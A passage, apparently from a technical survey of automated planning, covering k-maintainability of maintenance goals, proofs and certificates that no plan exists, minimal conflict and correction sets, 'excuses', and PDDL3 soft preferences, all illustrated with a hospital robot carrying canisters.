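- a finite set of states, with the actions and events possible in each state and the states they may lead to;
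- a set S of start states and a set E of desired states;
- a control function K, which gives one agent action for each state in which the agent needs to act.

The closure of S under K contains every state that the system can reach from S through any mixture of events and the actions that K prescribes. K *k-maintains* S with respect to E if, from every state in the closure, the system reaches a state in E after at most k actions when the agent follows K and no event occurs. A state already in E needs zero actions. S is k-maintainable if such a K exists.

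If an event interrupts a repair, the resulting state is also in the closure, so the agent again needs at most k steps without interference to restore the condition. Because the closure depends on K, the agent can keep a dangerous state out of it by choosing actions that never lead there.

Temporal logic can express this if the model has an extra fact I that is true in exactly those states that an event has just produced. For k = 2 and a desired condition D, the formula is

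□(D ∨ ○(D ∨ I) ∨ ○○(D ∨ I))

From every state, either D is true now or within two steps, or an event occurs during those steps. The formula that Baral and colleagues print is also satisfied when I is true in the present state. Since I is true in the state that an event has just produced, the agent gets one step too many after each event.

The 2008 paper corrects Nakamura and colleagues' belief that every stabilizable system is also maintainable. Suppose the robot is behind a door that only staff can open, and the door opening is the only possible next event. Every infinite trajectory in the model then includes that event, so the system may be stabilizable. But the robot can't reach its dock by its own actions, however long the environment goes without interfering.

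### Two limits for the robot

The store is k-maintainable with respect to the dock for k = 3. The control function sends the robot from the store to the yard, then to the porch, then to the dock. The closure contains only these four states, and from each of them the robot needs at most three steps without interference to reach the dock.

The robot cannot maintain the condition with k = 2. Only the route through the ward is short enough, but taking it adds the ward to the closure, along with the state in which a visitor has switched the robot off. The robot cannot recover from that state, however many steps pass without interference. If visitors never switched the robot off, k = 2 would be possible.

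An algorithm from the 2000 paper fails on this example even when k is unlimited. It always takes the first step of a shortest path, so it sends the robot into the ward, finds no way out of "switched off", and reports failure without trying the yard.

In one experiment in the 2008 paper, each buffer holds up to ten objects, both contain one at the start, and the goal is to empty both. No control function exists for k = 20, but one does for k = 21. Nine objects might arrive before the agent acts, leaving ten in the first buffer and one in the second. Emptying them takes ten moves and eleven processing steps. The agent can ensure that it never needs more than these 21 steps by processing each object before it moves the next. If it let both buffers fill up, it would need 30.

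### Finding a control function in polynomial time

Baral and Eiter gave the first polynomial-time algorithm that finds a k-maintaining control function whenever one exists. They translate the problem into propositional logic. For each state s and each number i from 0 to k, a variable Far(s, i) means that the agent can't count on reaching a desired state from s within i quiet steps. When every action has a single outcome, the rules are:

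- Far(s, 0) is true if s is not a desired state.
- If Far(s, i + 1) is true, so is Far(s, i).
- For an undesired state s and i ≥ 1, if Far(s′, i − 1) is true for every state s′ that the agent can reach from s with one action, then Far(s, i) is true.
- If an event can lead from s to s′ and Far(s′, k) is true, then Far(s, k) is true.
- Far(s, k) must be false for every start state s.

Each rule is a Horn clause, which has the form "if all of these are true, then that is true" or "this must not be true". A program can test whether a set of Horn clauses can be true together without guessing. It starts with the known facts, applies the rules until nothing new follows, and checks whether the results violate a prohibition. For arbitrary propositional formulas, the same test may require trying many combinations of truth values.

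The rules have to be worded in terms of failure. Put positively, the third rule would say that if the robot can get from the store to the dock within three steps, it can get there within two from the yard *or* from the ward. With an "or" in the conclusion, the program would have to guess. The negative version has both alternatives in the premise, joined by "and": the store fails if the yard and the ward both fail.

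For k = 3, the program derives the following.

| State s | Values of i for which Far(s, i) is true | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 0, 1, 2, 3 | No action leads to another state |
| Ward | 0, 1, 2, 3 | An event leads to "switched off" |
| Store | 0, 1, 2 | The yard is two drives from the dock, and the ward fails |
| Yard | 0, 1 | The porch is one drive from the dock |
| Porch | 0 | The dock is one drive away |
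| Dock | None | It is the desired state |

Far(store, 3) is not among the results, so a control function exists. The program constructs it by picking, in each usable state, an action that leads to a state with a smaller remaining distance. For k = 2, the same rules produce Far(store, 2), which the last rule forbids, so no control function exists.

If an action can have several outcomes, the program also needs variables for individual actions. An action fails if any of its outcomes fails, and a state fails if all its actions fail. These rules are still Horn clauses.

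The running time is proportional to k times the size of the problem. To find out whether a system is maintainable for some k, the program can set k to the number of states. Baral and colleagues also give a faster algorithm for this, but it can give a wrong answer when the agent can wait or move in cycles. It first finds the states from which agent actions lead to E, then prunes them much as the safety fixpoint does. In the variant where staff can push the robot into the ward, the algorithm prunes the ward and the yard but keeps the store because the robot can wait there, even though waiting never gets it to the dock. Repeating both phases until neither changes anything would correct this.

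In the experiments on a desktop computer, the largest buffer problem with a solution at k = 65 had 961 states. A logic-programming solver took 18 to 53 seconds, depending on the encoding, to determine that a control function existed. Programs based on the explicit list of clauses ran out of memory.

### What a compact description costs

An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states can still be impractical when there are too many states to list. In a STRIPS-style description, the kind PDDL uses, thirty yes-or-no facts allow about a billion states. Baral and colleagues work out the complexity of deciding k-maintainability, with k as part of the input, both for explicitly listed states and for STRIPS-style descriptions.

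| Environment and actions | States listed one by one | States described by facts |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous events possible | PTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| No events, actions with several possible outcomes | PTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| No events, actions with one outcome | NL-complete | PSPACE-complete |

A PTIME-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time, but running many processors in parallel probably won't speed it up much. An EXPTIME-complete problem provably needs exponential time in the worst case. NL-complete problems, which include finding a path in a graph, are probably easier than PTIME-complete ones. The bottom right entry, PSPACE-complete, is also the complexity of classical planning.

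The results with events hold even when k = 1, there is only one event, and each action has one outcome. A short repair time therefore doesn't guarantee an easy problem, because events can link many one-step repairs into a long chain in which each repair depends on earlier choices. Without events, a fixed small k does make the problem easier.

### When the quiet window never comes

If the environment interferes often enough, it can prevent the agent from ever restoring the condition, even if the agent's control function is correct. Saribatur's *Reactive Policies in Dynamic Environments for Action Languages* gives the example of an agent searching for a missing person who keeps running away. The agent's policy may be guaranteed to find the person only if they stay still for long enough.

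k-maintainability is therefore most useful when somebody controls the disturbances. A database can hold back outside updates until its automatic repairs are finished. Nakamura and colleagues point out that if each step takes at most t units of time, it is enough to admit one event per k × t units. If each of the robot's drives takes four minutes, staff should leave it alone for twelve minutes after moving it. A designer can also start from the number of requests that the system must accept and work out how small k has to be.

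If no one can prevent interference, the designer can ask how much of it the agent tolerates. A set of states is (k, l)-supportable if some control function always reaches a desired state within k transitions, provided that at most l of them are events. With one event allowed, the robot needs up to six transitions: two drives to the porch, an event that returns it to the store, and three drives to the dock. With l events, it needs up to 3(l + 1). No k works for an unlimited number of events, which again shows that the dock isn't stabilizable.

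Even in a cooperative environment, the condition is false while the agent restores it. This is acceptable for a dirty room or a robot away from its dock, but not for a canister in a ward full of patients, because removing the canister doesn't undo the exposure. Preventing irreversible harm requires the stronger guarantee of the safety fixpoint.

The robot's control function for k = 3 avoids the visitor's switch only because no path leads from "switched off" back to the dock. Suppose the robot could restart itself and would then be in the ward again. From "switched off", it would need one step to restart and one to reach the dock, so the ward route would become valid for k = 2. If each shutdown ruined a sample on board, the robot could ruin sample after sample and still satisfy the definition.

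A designer with both kinds of condition can first compute the safety fixpoint for the harms that must never happen and remove every agent action that might leave it. She then looks for a k-maintaining control function that uses only the remaining states and actions. If none exists for any k, the agent can't reliably restore the condition without risking one of those harms.

### Agents that commit to several actions

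A control function chooses again after every step. Many robots instead choose a short plan, carry it out and then look around. Saribatur, Baral and Eiter (2017), in *Reactive Maintenance Policies over Equalized States in Dynamic Environments*, extend k-maintainability to policies of this kind, in an environment that can act at the same time as the agent. Carrying out a plan can end in three ways:

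- the agent completes it;
- the environment makes the remaining actions impossible, so the agent stops and chooses a new plan;
- the agent notices that a new plan could now take it directly to its main goal, so it abandons the old one.

A checkpoint is a state where the agent chooses its next plan. The policy k-maintains the goal if, from every checkpoint the agent might reach, it can achieve the goal within k further plans when the environment doesn't interfere. Since one plan may contain several actions, the agent may need a period without interference that is much longer than k actions. A designer who wants to turn k into a deadline has to allow for the longest plan.

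In the main example, an agent looks for a person in a supermarket laid out as a 5 × 9 grid. It walks from aisle to aisle along one row, crosses to the other row at the end, and walks back along that row, again from aisle to aisle. As soon as it sees the person, it goes towards them. This policy 9-maintains the goal of reaching the person. In a smaller example, a sliding door keeps moving up and down between the agent and its target, and the policy 4-maintains the goal of reaching the target.

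Many of the supermarket's states differ only in where the unseen person is, which doesn't affect what the agent does next. Saribatur and colleagues group such states and check the policy on the groups. They must still record whether the environment has moved, since otherwise the program couldn't detect a quiet period. If the check succeeds, the policy is guaranteed to k-maintain the goal in the full system. The converse requires further restrictions on the grouping, so without them the check may fail even when the policy does k-maintain the goal.

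### Acting before the condition fails

All these agents respond after something has gone wrong. Duff, Harland and Thangarajah (2006) call a maintenance goal *reactive* if the agent acts on it only once the condition is false, and *proactive* if the agent also tries to predict and prevent the failure. They worked on agent programming, where a designer writes a library of plans and the agent chooses among them as it runs. With the reactive goal "keep the battery above 20%", the robot sets out on a long delivery at 25% and goes to recharge when the level falls below 20%, possibly far from the dock. With the proactive version, it first estimates how much charge the delivery will use and recharges before leaving.

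Looking ahead helps most with failures that the agent's own plans would cause. The agent can't predict that a visitor will press a switch. A proactive goal also needs a reactive part, because the estimate may be wrong or an event may drain the battery anyway.

Chrpa and colleagues proposed planning between safe states in 2020 to deal with events that can lead to a dead end. They call a state safe if events alone can't take the agent from it to a dead end. Their planner limits the number of consecutive steps the agent spends outside safe states, and favors plans that events can't disrupt. In their experiments, agents that moved between safe states this way reached their goals effectively, even though events could have destroyed the agents.

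This approach accepts some risks that the safety fixpoint excludes. If staff can push the robot from the yard into the ward, the fixpoint rules out leaving the store. But the store, the porch and the dock are still safe states, and only the yard lies between the store and the porch. A planner that tolerates one unsafe state at a time would let the robot cross the yard without stopping. Staff might still push it into the ward as it crosses, so the hospital has to decide whether reaching the dock is worth that risk.

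## When the constraints leave no plan

Constraints that are each reasonable can leave no valid plan when they apply together. Suppose the hospital robot has to take two canisters from the store to the lab under three hard constraints:

- A: no canister is ever in the ward;
- B: the gate is open during at most one unbroken period;
- C: the gate is open only while the robot is in the store or the yard.

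As before, the robot starts in the store, carries one canister at a time and must leave the gate closed at the end. For any two of the constraints, there is a plan that satisfies both.

| Constraints kept | Shortest plan | Actions | How it breaks the remaining constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Open the gate once and close it after the second loaded crossing | 12 | In s₄ the robot is in the lab while the gate is open |
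| A and C | Close the gate after each loaded crossing | 14 | In s₁₀ the gate opens for a second time |
| B and C | Take both canisters through the ward | 10 | In s₂ a canister is in the ward |

No plan satisfies all three constraints. The robot loads only in the store and unloads only in the lab, so A forces it to carry each canister through the open gate. Between the two crossings, it has to unload the first canister in the lab, and C requires the gate to be closed while the robot is there. The second crossing then needs a second open period, which B forbids.

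### Four reasons for an empty answer

A planner may return no plan because a constraint is already false at the start. For example, A is false if someone has left a canister in the ward. A program can detect this by evaluating each constraint once in the initial state.

The goal may also contradict a constraint. If the order were to deliver a canister to the ward, the last state would have to satisfy both the order and A, which is impossible. A program can detect this by testing whether the goal and the constraint can be true together. The test can take exponential time for a complicated formula, but it doesn't require searching through plans.

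Neither test detects the conflict between A, B and C, because all three hold in the initial state and in the desired final state, where both canisters are in the lab and the gate is closed. The conflict arises only from what the robot can carry and how the rooms connect, which are part of the dynamics.

Finally, the planner may have run out of time or memory without determining whether a plan exists. This is hard to tell apart from a conflict in the dynamics. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, and all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. In theory, establishing that there is no plan is no harder than establishing that there is one, because an algorithm that always answers correctly handles both cases. In practice, a good guess can end the search early if a plan exists, whereas a proof that none exists has to account for every state the agent can reach.

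Most research has gone into finding plans, as Eriksson, Röger and Helmert note in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (2017). Heuristics that guide a search quickly towards the goal are of little use when no plan exists. Some planners also skip actions that look unhelpful, so exhausting their search does not prove that there is no plan. For a safety specification, the danger is that someone mistakes a timeout for a conflict and drops a constraint that a longer search could have satisfied.

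### Recognising states that are already doomed

A planner can prove a problem unsolvable sooner if it recognises, before a violation occurs, that the goal cannot be reached without one. In the earlier example of the small room whose only exit leads to the ward, the planner would no longer have to try all 1,024 settings of the light switches.

A trap is a set of states that contains no goal state and that no action can leave. Steinmetz and colleagues adapted this idea to planning with a condition to avoid. Their kind of trap may contain goal states that break the condition, and an action may leave the trap if it starts or ends in a state that breaks the condition. "Robot in the small room with canister 1 on board" describes such a trap and covers every switch setting. Canister 1 isn't in the lab, so the goal isn't met, flipping a switch moves neither the robot nor the canister, and the only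 way out breaks A.

A program can compute traps before the search. It lists every combination of, say, two facts, along with the condition to avoid. It then deletes any combination that is compatible with a permitted goal state, or from which a permitted action could lead to a state that matches nothing left on the list. It repeats this step until it finds nothing more to delete.

The planner can also learn traps as it searches. When it has explored a group of states and found every way out blocked, it looks for a few facts that explain why. In the small room, it could drop the facts about the switches and keep the robot's position and load. It then wouldn't have to search the room again when the robot arrived with the other canister already delivered.

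Another method groups many states into blocks and searches the much smaller graph of blocks. If every path from a block to the goal passes through a block where the forbidden condition always holds, no state in the first block has a permitted plan. Steinmetz and colleagues illustrate this with a goal that requires a fact x, which requires a forbidden fact y. If the blocks ignore x, the graph contains a path that avoids y. The program tries that path in the real problem, finds that an action fails because x is false, and splits the block by the value of x. Every remaining path then passes through a block where y holds, which proves that no permitted plan exists.

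They tested these methods on 290 unsolvable and 573 solvable tasks, with 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory for each.

| Method | Proved unsolvable (of 290) | Plans found (of 573) |
|---|---|---|
| Add the ban to every precondition and the goal | 37 | 43 |
| Compile the ban into an automaton | 40 | 93 |
| Compile the ban into a derived fact | 65 | 152 |
| Discard states that break the ban | 83 | 271 |
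| Blocks, refined around the ban first | 101 | 139 |
| Learned traps | 107 | 269 |
| Traps of two facts, extended by learning | 139 | 279 |

Traps helped greatly in proving tasks unsolvable but hardly at all in finding plans. The benchmark favours them somewhat. For the road-map problems, the researchers repeatedly found a permitted plan and banned a combination of two or three roads that it used, until no permitted plan was left, so the bans were always the cause of the conflict. Even so, the best method in the table left 151 of the 290 tasks undecided.

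### A competition for proving that no plan exists

The Unsolvability International Planning Competition of 2016 tested classical planners on a mixture of solvable and unsolvable problems. A planner had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory for each problem to answer "solvable", "unsolvable" or "unknown". It earned points only for identifying unsolvable problems, but one false "unsolvable" disqualified it from the whole domain. The organisers wanted some solvable problems to be difficult, so that a planner couldn't just answer "unsolvable" whenever it failed to find a plan.

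*Fast Downward Aidos* (Seipp, Pommerening and colleagues, 2016) describes the winning planner, which runs several techniques in turn. One uses a database of partial descriptions of states from which the goal cannot be reached. The planner finds these descriptions by solving simplified versions of the problem.

Another method uses a numerical score that no action can lower. If the initial state scores higher than every goal state, the goal is unreachable. Suppose a worker has to tighten three nuts with two spanners, each of which works only once. The score is the number of loose nuts plus the number of used spanners, so it starts at three. Tightening a nut leaves one fewer loose nut and one more used spanner, so the score stays at three. A goal state has no loose nuts and at most two used spanners, so its score is at most two. A linear program can search for suitable scores.

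After the competition, Seipp and colleagues reran the main version of Aidos on the same hardware, and it proved 263 tasks unsolvable. Eriksson and colleagues' later experiments list 338 unsolvable tasks in the competition's domains, which would put the success rate at about 78%. The scoring technique alone proved 234, and a breadth-first search with no heuristic proved 174 after the same preprocessing. Simple exhaustive search can therefore prove many of these tasks unsolvable, at least on problems of this size.

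A designer with trajectory constraints would have to compile them away before using a planner like Aidos. This may call for some caution, because all three of Steinmetz and colleagues' compilations proved fewer tasks unsolvable than simply discarding forbidden states did.

### Evidence that another program can check

A validator can check a plan by carrying it out in the model. The answer "unsolvable" gives it nothing to carry out, although the answer may be wrong because of a software bug or a hardware fault. Eriksson and colleagues therefore make the planner produce a certificate, which describes a set of states with three properties:

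- the set contains the initial state;
- it contains no goal state;
- no action leads from a state in the set to a state outside it.

An agent that starts in such a set can never reach the goal. Every unsolvable problem has at least one certificate, because the set of all reachable states qualifies.

For the two canisters, assume that a compiler has already blocked every action that would break A, B or C. The following set of states is then a certificate. In every state in the set, the robot carries at most one canister, and a canister on board counts as "in the store" while the robot is there.

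| Gate | States in the set |
|---|---|
| Not opened yet | Both canisters are in the store |
| Open | The robot is in the store or the yard, and no canister is in the lab |
| Closed again | At least one canister is in the store |

The initial state belongs to the first row, and no row contains a state with both canisters in the lab and the gate closed. No action leads out of the set either. Before the gate opens, a loaded robot can't leave the store. While the gate is open, C keeps the robot out of the lab, so it can't unload there. When the robot closes the gate, it is carrying at most one canister, so at least one is still in the store. From then on, B keeps the gate closed and A keeps a loaded robot out of the ward, which means the canister in the store can't leave.

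A planner writes the set as a logical formula because listing the states would usually be impractical. If the formula has a suitable form, a separate program can verify it in time polynomial in the sizes of the formula and the problem, though the formula can be very large.

Eriksson and colleagues added certificates to the planner Fast Downward and tested it with two heuristics on 702 unsolvable tasks. The planner had 30 minutes per task and the verifier four hours.

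| Heuristic | Proved unsolvable without a certificate | Certificate produced | Certificate verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| hmax, which ignores that actions make facts false | 212 | 136 | 123 |
| Merge-and-shrink, which uses a simplified map of the states | 223 | 191 | 155 |

About 58% of the original planner's proofs thus led to a verified certificate with one heuristic, and 70% with the other. Both programs were unoptimised prototypes, so these figures show that certification is feasible but not how well it could work. A certificate also covers only the problem that the planner received. If the model leaves out the lift between the store and the lab, a correct certificate will prove that a delivery is impossible in the model even though it is possible in reality.

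### Which requirements are in conflict

A program can check a certificate that a planning problem has no solution, but *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* argues that such certificates do little to help people understand why. A designer would rather know which requirements conflict. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), which uses language models to explain planning results, relies on two definitions to describe these conflicts and how to resolve them. A minimal unsolvable subset is a set of goals that no plan can satisfy together, although dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable. A minimal correction set is a set of goals whose removal makes the problem solvable, while removing only some of them does not.

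PDDL3 treats hard constraints as additional goals, so the same definitions cover them. The canister problem has six requirements: deliver canister 1, deliver canister 2, close the gate at the end, and satisfy A, B and C. Its only minimal unsolvable subset contains all of these except closing the gate, which does not contribute to the conflict. Dropping either delivery or any one of A, B and C makes the problem solvable, so there are five minimal correction sets, each with one member.

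Now suppose the hospital adds D, which bans the robot from the ward even when it is empty. D forbids everything that A does, so there are two minimal conflicts:

- both deliveries with A, B and C;
- both deliveries with D, B and C.

A correction set has to remove at least one member of every conflict. Dropping A alone no longer helps, because D still closes the ward to canisters. Canister 1, canister 2, B and C are now each a minimal correction set on their own, and the pair A and D is another. In general, the minimal correction sets are exactly the sets that include at least one member of every minimal conflict and would miss a conflict if any member were left out.

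A simple way to find one minimal conflict is to remove the requirements one at a time. If the problem is still unsolvable without a requirement, the program drops that requirement permanently; otherwise, it puts the requirement back. With n requirements this takes n tests, but each test is a planning problem and may time out. If the program counts a timeout as "unsolvable", it may return a set that isn't a conflict. If it puts the requirement back instead, the result is still a conflict, though perhaps not a minimal one.

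Another kind of explanation identifies where every attempt fails. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) applies it to problems with continuous change. An inevitable waypoint is a set of states that every valid plan would have to pass through. If the agent can't reach the waypoint, the smaller problem of reaching it serves as the explanation. In the canister problem, every valid plan would at some point need one canister in the lab and the other in the yard. The robot can deliver one canister but can't then bring the other as far as the yard. This is easier to understand than a list of five requirements, but it doesn't show the designer which of them to change.

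### Excuses

The requirements may be sensible but impossible to meet from the initial state. In *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010) look for small changes to that state that would make a plan possible. They were working on a household robot whose sensors often failed, for instance by missing an object on a table, and they wanted it to tell its user what had gone wrong.

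An excuse may change facts or add objects, but it may not change anything that could directly make the goal true, so "if the canisters were already in the lab" is not an excuse. Dropping a goal doesn't count either, so lifting A, B or C isn't an excuse by this definition.

Göbelbecker and colleagues rank excuses at three levels:

- An excuse is acceptable if no part of its changes would be enough.
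- It is good if no better excuse explains it. "If the door were unlocked" is a poor excuse when the robot could unlock the door itself if it had the key, so the missing key is the better explanation.
- It is perfect if it has the lowest cost among the good ones.

Sometimes either of two excuses would make the other achievable. In one example, the robot could reach its goal if a certain door were unlocked or if it held that door's key. It could use the key to unlock the door, but it could also get the key if the door were already unlocked. Both excuses then count as good, even if adding a new object, such as a spare key, would give a better one.

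Their program finds excuses by adding special actions that change the initial state and are allowed only before the first ordinary action. These actions have such high costs that an optimal planner uses as few of them as it can. The special actions at the start of the resulting plan are the excuse. If the number of new objects is suitably limited, deciding whether an excuse exists is as hard as planning itself.

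In the canister example, one excuse is adding a second robot to the store. Both robots could load canisters, drive through the gate during a single open period, and continue to the lab after the gate closed.

Göbelbecker and colleagues tested the program by deleting facts and objects from competition problems. With a fast planner that doesn't guarantee optimal results, every run on the logistics problems took under 5 seconds, and all but one on the rover problems took under 10. In the storage domain, some runs took about 13 minutes, and the largest damaged problems had no result after 30 minutes. The fast planner sometimes suggested more changes than necessary. For one damaged rover problem, its excuse had a cost of 5, while an optimal planner found one with a cost of 2.

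When a compiler has added monitoring atoms, the designer should exclude them from the facts that an excuse may change. Suppose the hospital requires an inspection before the first canister leaves the store, and the inspector is away. One possible excuse is "if the inspection had already taken place", which the program can produce by setting the monitoring atom that records inspections to true. Someone who acted on this excuse by editing the record would get a plan, but the inspection would still not have taken place.

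### Refusing, asking or doing part of the job

Once it is clear that no plan exists, the robot can refuse, as Weld and Etzioni wanted their software agent to do. Refusal keeps the robot from causing the forbidden harm, but it also leaves the lab without the chemical, which is a problem if the lab needs it urgently.

The robot can also use the minimal correction sets to ask whether it may leave out one canister or break A, B or C. Different people have the authority to approve these options. The technician who ordered the canisters can withdraw one, but only someone responsible for the patients should be able to lift A. PDDL3 doesn't record who may lift a constraint, so a designer would have to store that along with the reason for each constraint.

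The robot can achieve part of the goal with every constraint still in place, by taking one canister through the yard in six actions and leaving the other in the store. But this may prevent both canisters from crossing later. If staff could bring a second robot within the hour, the two robots could take both canisters across during one open period, but only if the first robot had not already used the only permitted opening.

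Partial delivery also exposes a loophole in B. Suppose the technician places two orders for one canister each. Each order has a valid plan in which the gate opens once, so the gate opens twice across both plans. The planner doesn't catch this because it restarts its count with every order. "Always" constraints such as A and C avoid this problem, since they hold over two consecutive plans if they hold in each. If the hospital wants to limit openings per day, the system has to carry its record of gate openings from one plan to the next.

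Changing the world first nearly always involves someone else, because if the robot could remove the obstacle with actions in its model, the planner would already have considered plans that do this. Someone must bring the second robot, or a designer must correct the model.

### Should the planner relax a constraint itself?

The case for allowing a small violation is strongest when nobody is available to ask and refusing would do more harm. If B exists only to spare the gate's motor and a patient's treatment depends on the second canister, the robot should open the gate twice. Asking too often also creates a risk that people will approve requests without reading them.

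The main objection to letting the planner choose which constraint to drop is that it has no information about why each constraint exists. In the canister problem, the plan has 10 actions if constraint A is dropped, 14 if B is dropped, and 12 if C is dropped. A planner that chose the shortest plan would therefore drop A, and the resulting plan would take both canisters past sleeping patients.

The planner may also find no plan because its information is faulty. If the camera has missed the only safe trolley, the model contains no safe plan, and relaxing a constraint exposes people to a risk that looking again could have avoided. Göbelbecker and colleagues' experience suggests that such faults are common in real robots.

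The arguments for relaxation therefore support letting the designer decide in advance which constraints the planner may break, rather than having the planner judge their importance. She can keep A hard and turn B into a preference, which the planner may break for a penalty. The planner might then break B because it ran out of time before finding a plan that satisfies B. If that matters, the hospital can require a verified certificate, before the robot opens the gate a second time, that no such plan exists.

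## Soft preferences with penalties

No plan for two canisters satisfies constraints A, B and C. Suppose the hospital will tolerate a canister in the ward when there is no alternative, so it makes A a preference and keeps B and C hard. A plan now exists, but it may take more canisters past the patients than necessary because of how PDDL3 counts violations.

### Syntax, validity and the plan metric

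A preference is a condition inside the keyword `preference`, usually with a name:

```
(:constraints
  (preference ward-rule
    (always (forall (?c - canister)
              (not (and (robot-at ward) (on-board ?c)))))))
(:metric minimize (+ (total-time)
                     (* 5 (is-violated ward-rule))))
```

A designer can also put preferences in the goal, where they apply to the last state, or in an action's preconditions, where they apply to the state in which the action occurs.

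PDDL3 treats every preference as true when checking whether a plan is valid, so a violation affects only the plan metric, the formula that the planner tries to minimise or maximise. The expression `(is-violated ward-rule)` counts the violated preferences named `ward-rule`. In a plan without durations, `total-time` is the number of actions, so the metric above adds 5 to the length of any plan that breaks the ward rule.

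Gerevini and Long, in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (2006), give an example with three preferences:

- p1, with weight 10: truck 1 is always clean;
- p2, with weight 5: package 2 ends up in Paris, and truck 1 is clean at some point;
- p3, with weight 1, whose content they leave open.

One plan violates p1 and p3 and scores 10 + 1 = 11. Another violates p2 and p3 and scores 5 + 1 = 6, so it is better. The second plan keeps the truck clean throughout, so it must violate p2 by failing to get the package to Paris. The weights make a clean truck worth more than the delivery.

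In Gerevini and Long's original proposal, an unnamed preference has a default weight of 1, but a named preference has no default weight. If a designer names a safety preference but forgets to include it in the metric, a plan can therefore violate it without penalty.

### One violation in all, or one per object

The position of "for all" determines how many preferences there are to violate. Gerevini and Long compare two ways of asking that tourists visit Paris:

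```
(preference VisitParis
  (forall (?x - tourist) (sometime (at ?x Paris))))

(forall (?x - tourist)
  (preference VisitParis (sometime (at ?x Paris))))
```

The upper version is a single preference about all the tourists, while the lower one creates a separate preference for each tourist, all with the same name. If three tourists miss Paris, the upper version gives a count of 1 and the lower version a count of 3.

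As hard constraints, the two versions would allow the same plans, so the choice between them matters only once a designer turns the constraint into a preference.

### After the first breach, the rest are free

The ward rule above is a single preference about all canisters. Because B and C are still hard constraints, at most one canister can go through the yard, so every plan breaks the rule at least once. The table compares the two options with a penalty of 5.

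| | Both canisters through the ward | One canister through each route |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 10 | 12 |
| Total with one preference for all canisters | 10 + 5 = **15** | 12 + 5 = 17 |
| Total with one preference per canister | 10 + 2 × 5 = 20 | 12 + 5 = **17** |

The hospital accepted one exposure because it was unavoidable, but with the single preference, an optimal planner takes both canisters through the ward to save two actions. Raising the penalty doesn't prevent the second exposure, because the penalty is the same whether one canister or both go through.

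The single preference can also fail to protect patients during larger orders, even when the robot could avoid the ward completely. Suppose the hospital lifts B, so that every canister can go through the yard. Moving two canisters takes 14 actions through the yard and 10 through the ward. The penalty of 5 raises the ward total to 15, so the robot uses the yard. Moving three canisters takes 22 actions through the yard and 16 through the ward. With the penalty, the ward total is 21, so the robot takes all three through the ward.

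The same happens if the rule is already broken at the start. Suppose it also covers canisters standing in the ward, and someone has left one there. Every plan then incurs the penalty, so the planner has no reason to keep other canisters out. If the rule were a hard constraint, no plan would be valid, and someone might notice the problem.

### Charging for each breach

The simplest remedy is to move "for all" outside the preference. Each canister then has its own penalty, and the robot sends one canister through each route when B and C are hard. If B is lifted, the yard route takes two extra actions per canister, so a penalty of 5 keeps the robot out of the ward for an order of any size. But PDDL3 still counts each canister only once, so the robot could take the same canister through the ward repeatedly, or leave it there all night, for a single penalty.

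Preferences in preconditions work differently, because PDDL3 counts a violation every time the action occurs. The designer could add this to both drives into the ward:

```
(preference ward-entry
  (forall (?c - canister) (not (on-board ?c))))
```

Three loaded trips through the ward would then incur three penalties. But the designer may miss an action, as with all hand-written preconditions. The penalty also depends on how many times a canister enters the ward, rather than how long it stays there.

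The designer can penalize the time a canister spends in the ward by adding a variable to the model that increases with every step the canister is there, and including that variable in the metric. This measures exposure more directly, but many fast planners can't use a metric of this kind. Gerevini and Long suggest a future extension of PDDL3 that would measure how long an `always` constraint is broken or how late a deadline is met.

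Several preferences with different thresholds can approximate a penalty that grows with the severity of a breach. In a 2006 competition problem about purchasing goods, three preferences together give a penalty of 30 if none of a product reaches the depot, then 12, 10, 8 and 0 as the amount rises from one level to four. A hospital whose tank fills in steps could set a penalty of 5 for exceeding level 10 and another 20 for exceeding level 12. The total penalty would be 5 for a peak of 11 and 25 for a peak of 13.

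### Turning soft goals into action costs

A planner that handles preferences has to decide which ones to satisfy and how to satisfy them. Keyder and Geffner, in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (2009), show that any planner that can minimise the sum of action costs can make both decisions at once. They consider soft goals, which are preferences about the last state, and give each soft goal p a utility u(p). The utility of a plan is the total utility of the soft goals it achieves minus the cost of its actions.

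Their compiler adds an action "end", after which no ordinary action is possible. For each soft goal p, the plan must then contain one of two actions:

- collect(p), which costs nothing but requires p to be true;
- forgo(p), which costs u(p) and requires p to be false.

Suppose the hospital bans canisters from the ward and makes closing the gate a soft goal with utility 3. For one canister, a plan that closes the gate takes six actions and then collects the goal at no extra cost, so its total cost is 6. A plan that leaves the gate open takes five actions but forgoes the goal, so its total cost is 5 + 3 = 8. A planner that minimises cost will therefore close the gate.

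In general, the cost of the compiled plan is the sum of all the u(p) minus the utility of the original plan. The sum is the same for every plan, so the compiled plan with the lowest cost corresponds to the original plan with the highest utility. The scheme also handles a penalty for a condition being true in the last state, because the compiler can replace it with a reward for the condition being false.

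Keyder and Geffner tested the compilation on 180 problems from the 2008 planning competition. The best planner with built-in support for soft goals solved 71 optimally, while the best cost-based planner solved 78 compiled versions. They also compared planners that don't guarantee optimal plans. On 110 problems, LAMA found the best plan for 97 according to their table, or 98 according to their text. The best planner with built-in support, MIPS-XXL, found the best plan for 34.

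An earlier comparison by other researchers had favoured planners with built-in support for soft goals. Keyder and Geffner attribute that result to an uninformative heuristic, which led the cost-based planner to forgo every soft goal, and to a missing optimisation. The optimisation, which their compiler includes, fixes the order in which the planner collects or forgoes goals. With ten soft goals, this leaves one way to finish each plan instead of over 3.6 million equivalent ones.

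### Preferences about the whole trajectory

*A Heuristic Search Approach to Planning with Temporally Extended Preferences* (Baier, Bacchus and McIlraith, 2007) describes HPlan-P, a planner that uses Baier and McIlraith's automata to turn a preference about the whole trajectory into a preference about one fact in the last state. For preferences about preconditions, HPlan-P adds a counter that rises with each violation.

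HPlan-P looks for its first plan using only the estimated distance to the hard goal. It then restarts and searches for plans with a better metric value. At each state, it can compute an optimistic bound on that value by assuming that the plan will satisfy every preference not already permanently violated. If the bound is no better than the best plan's value so far, the planner discards the state. When the bound is reliable and the search finishes, the last plan found is optimal. If time runs out first, the plan may contain violations that a longer search would have avoided.

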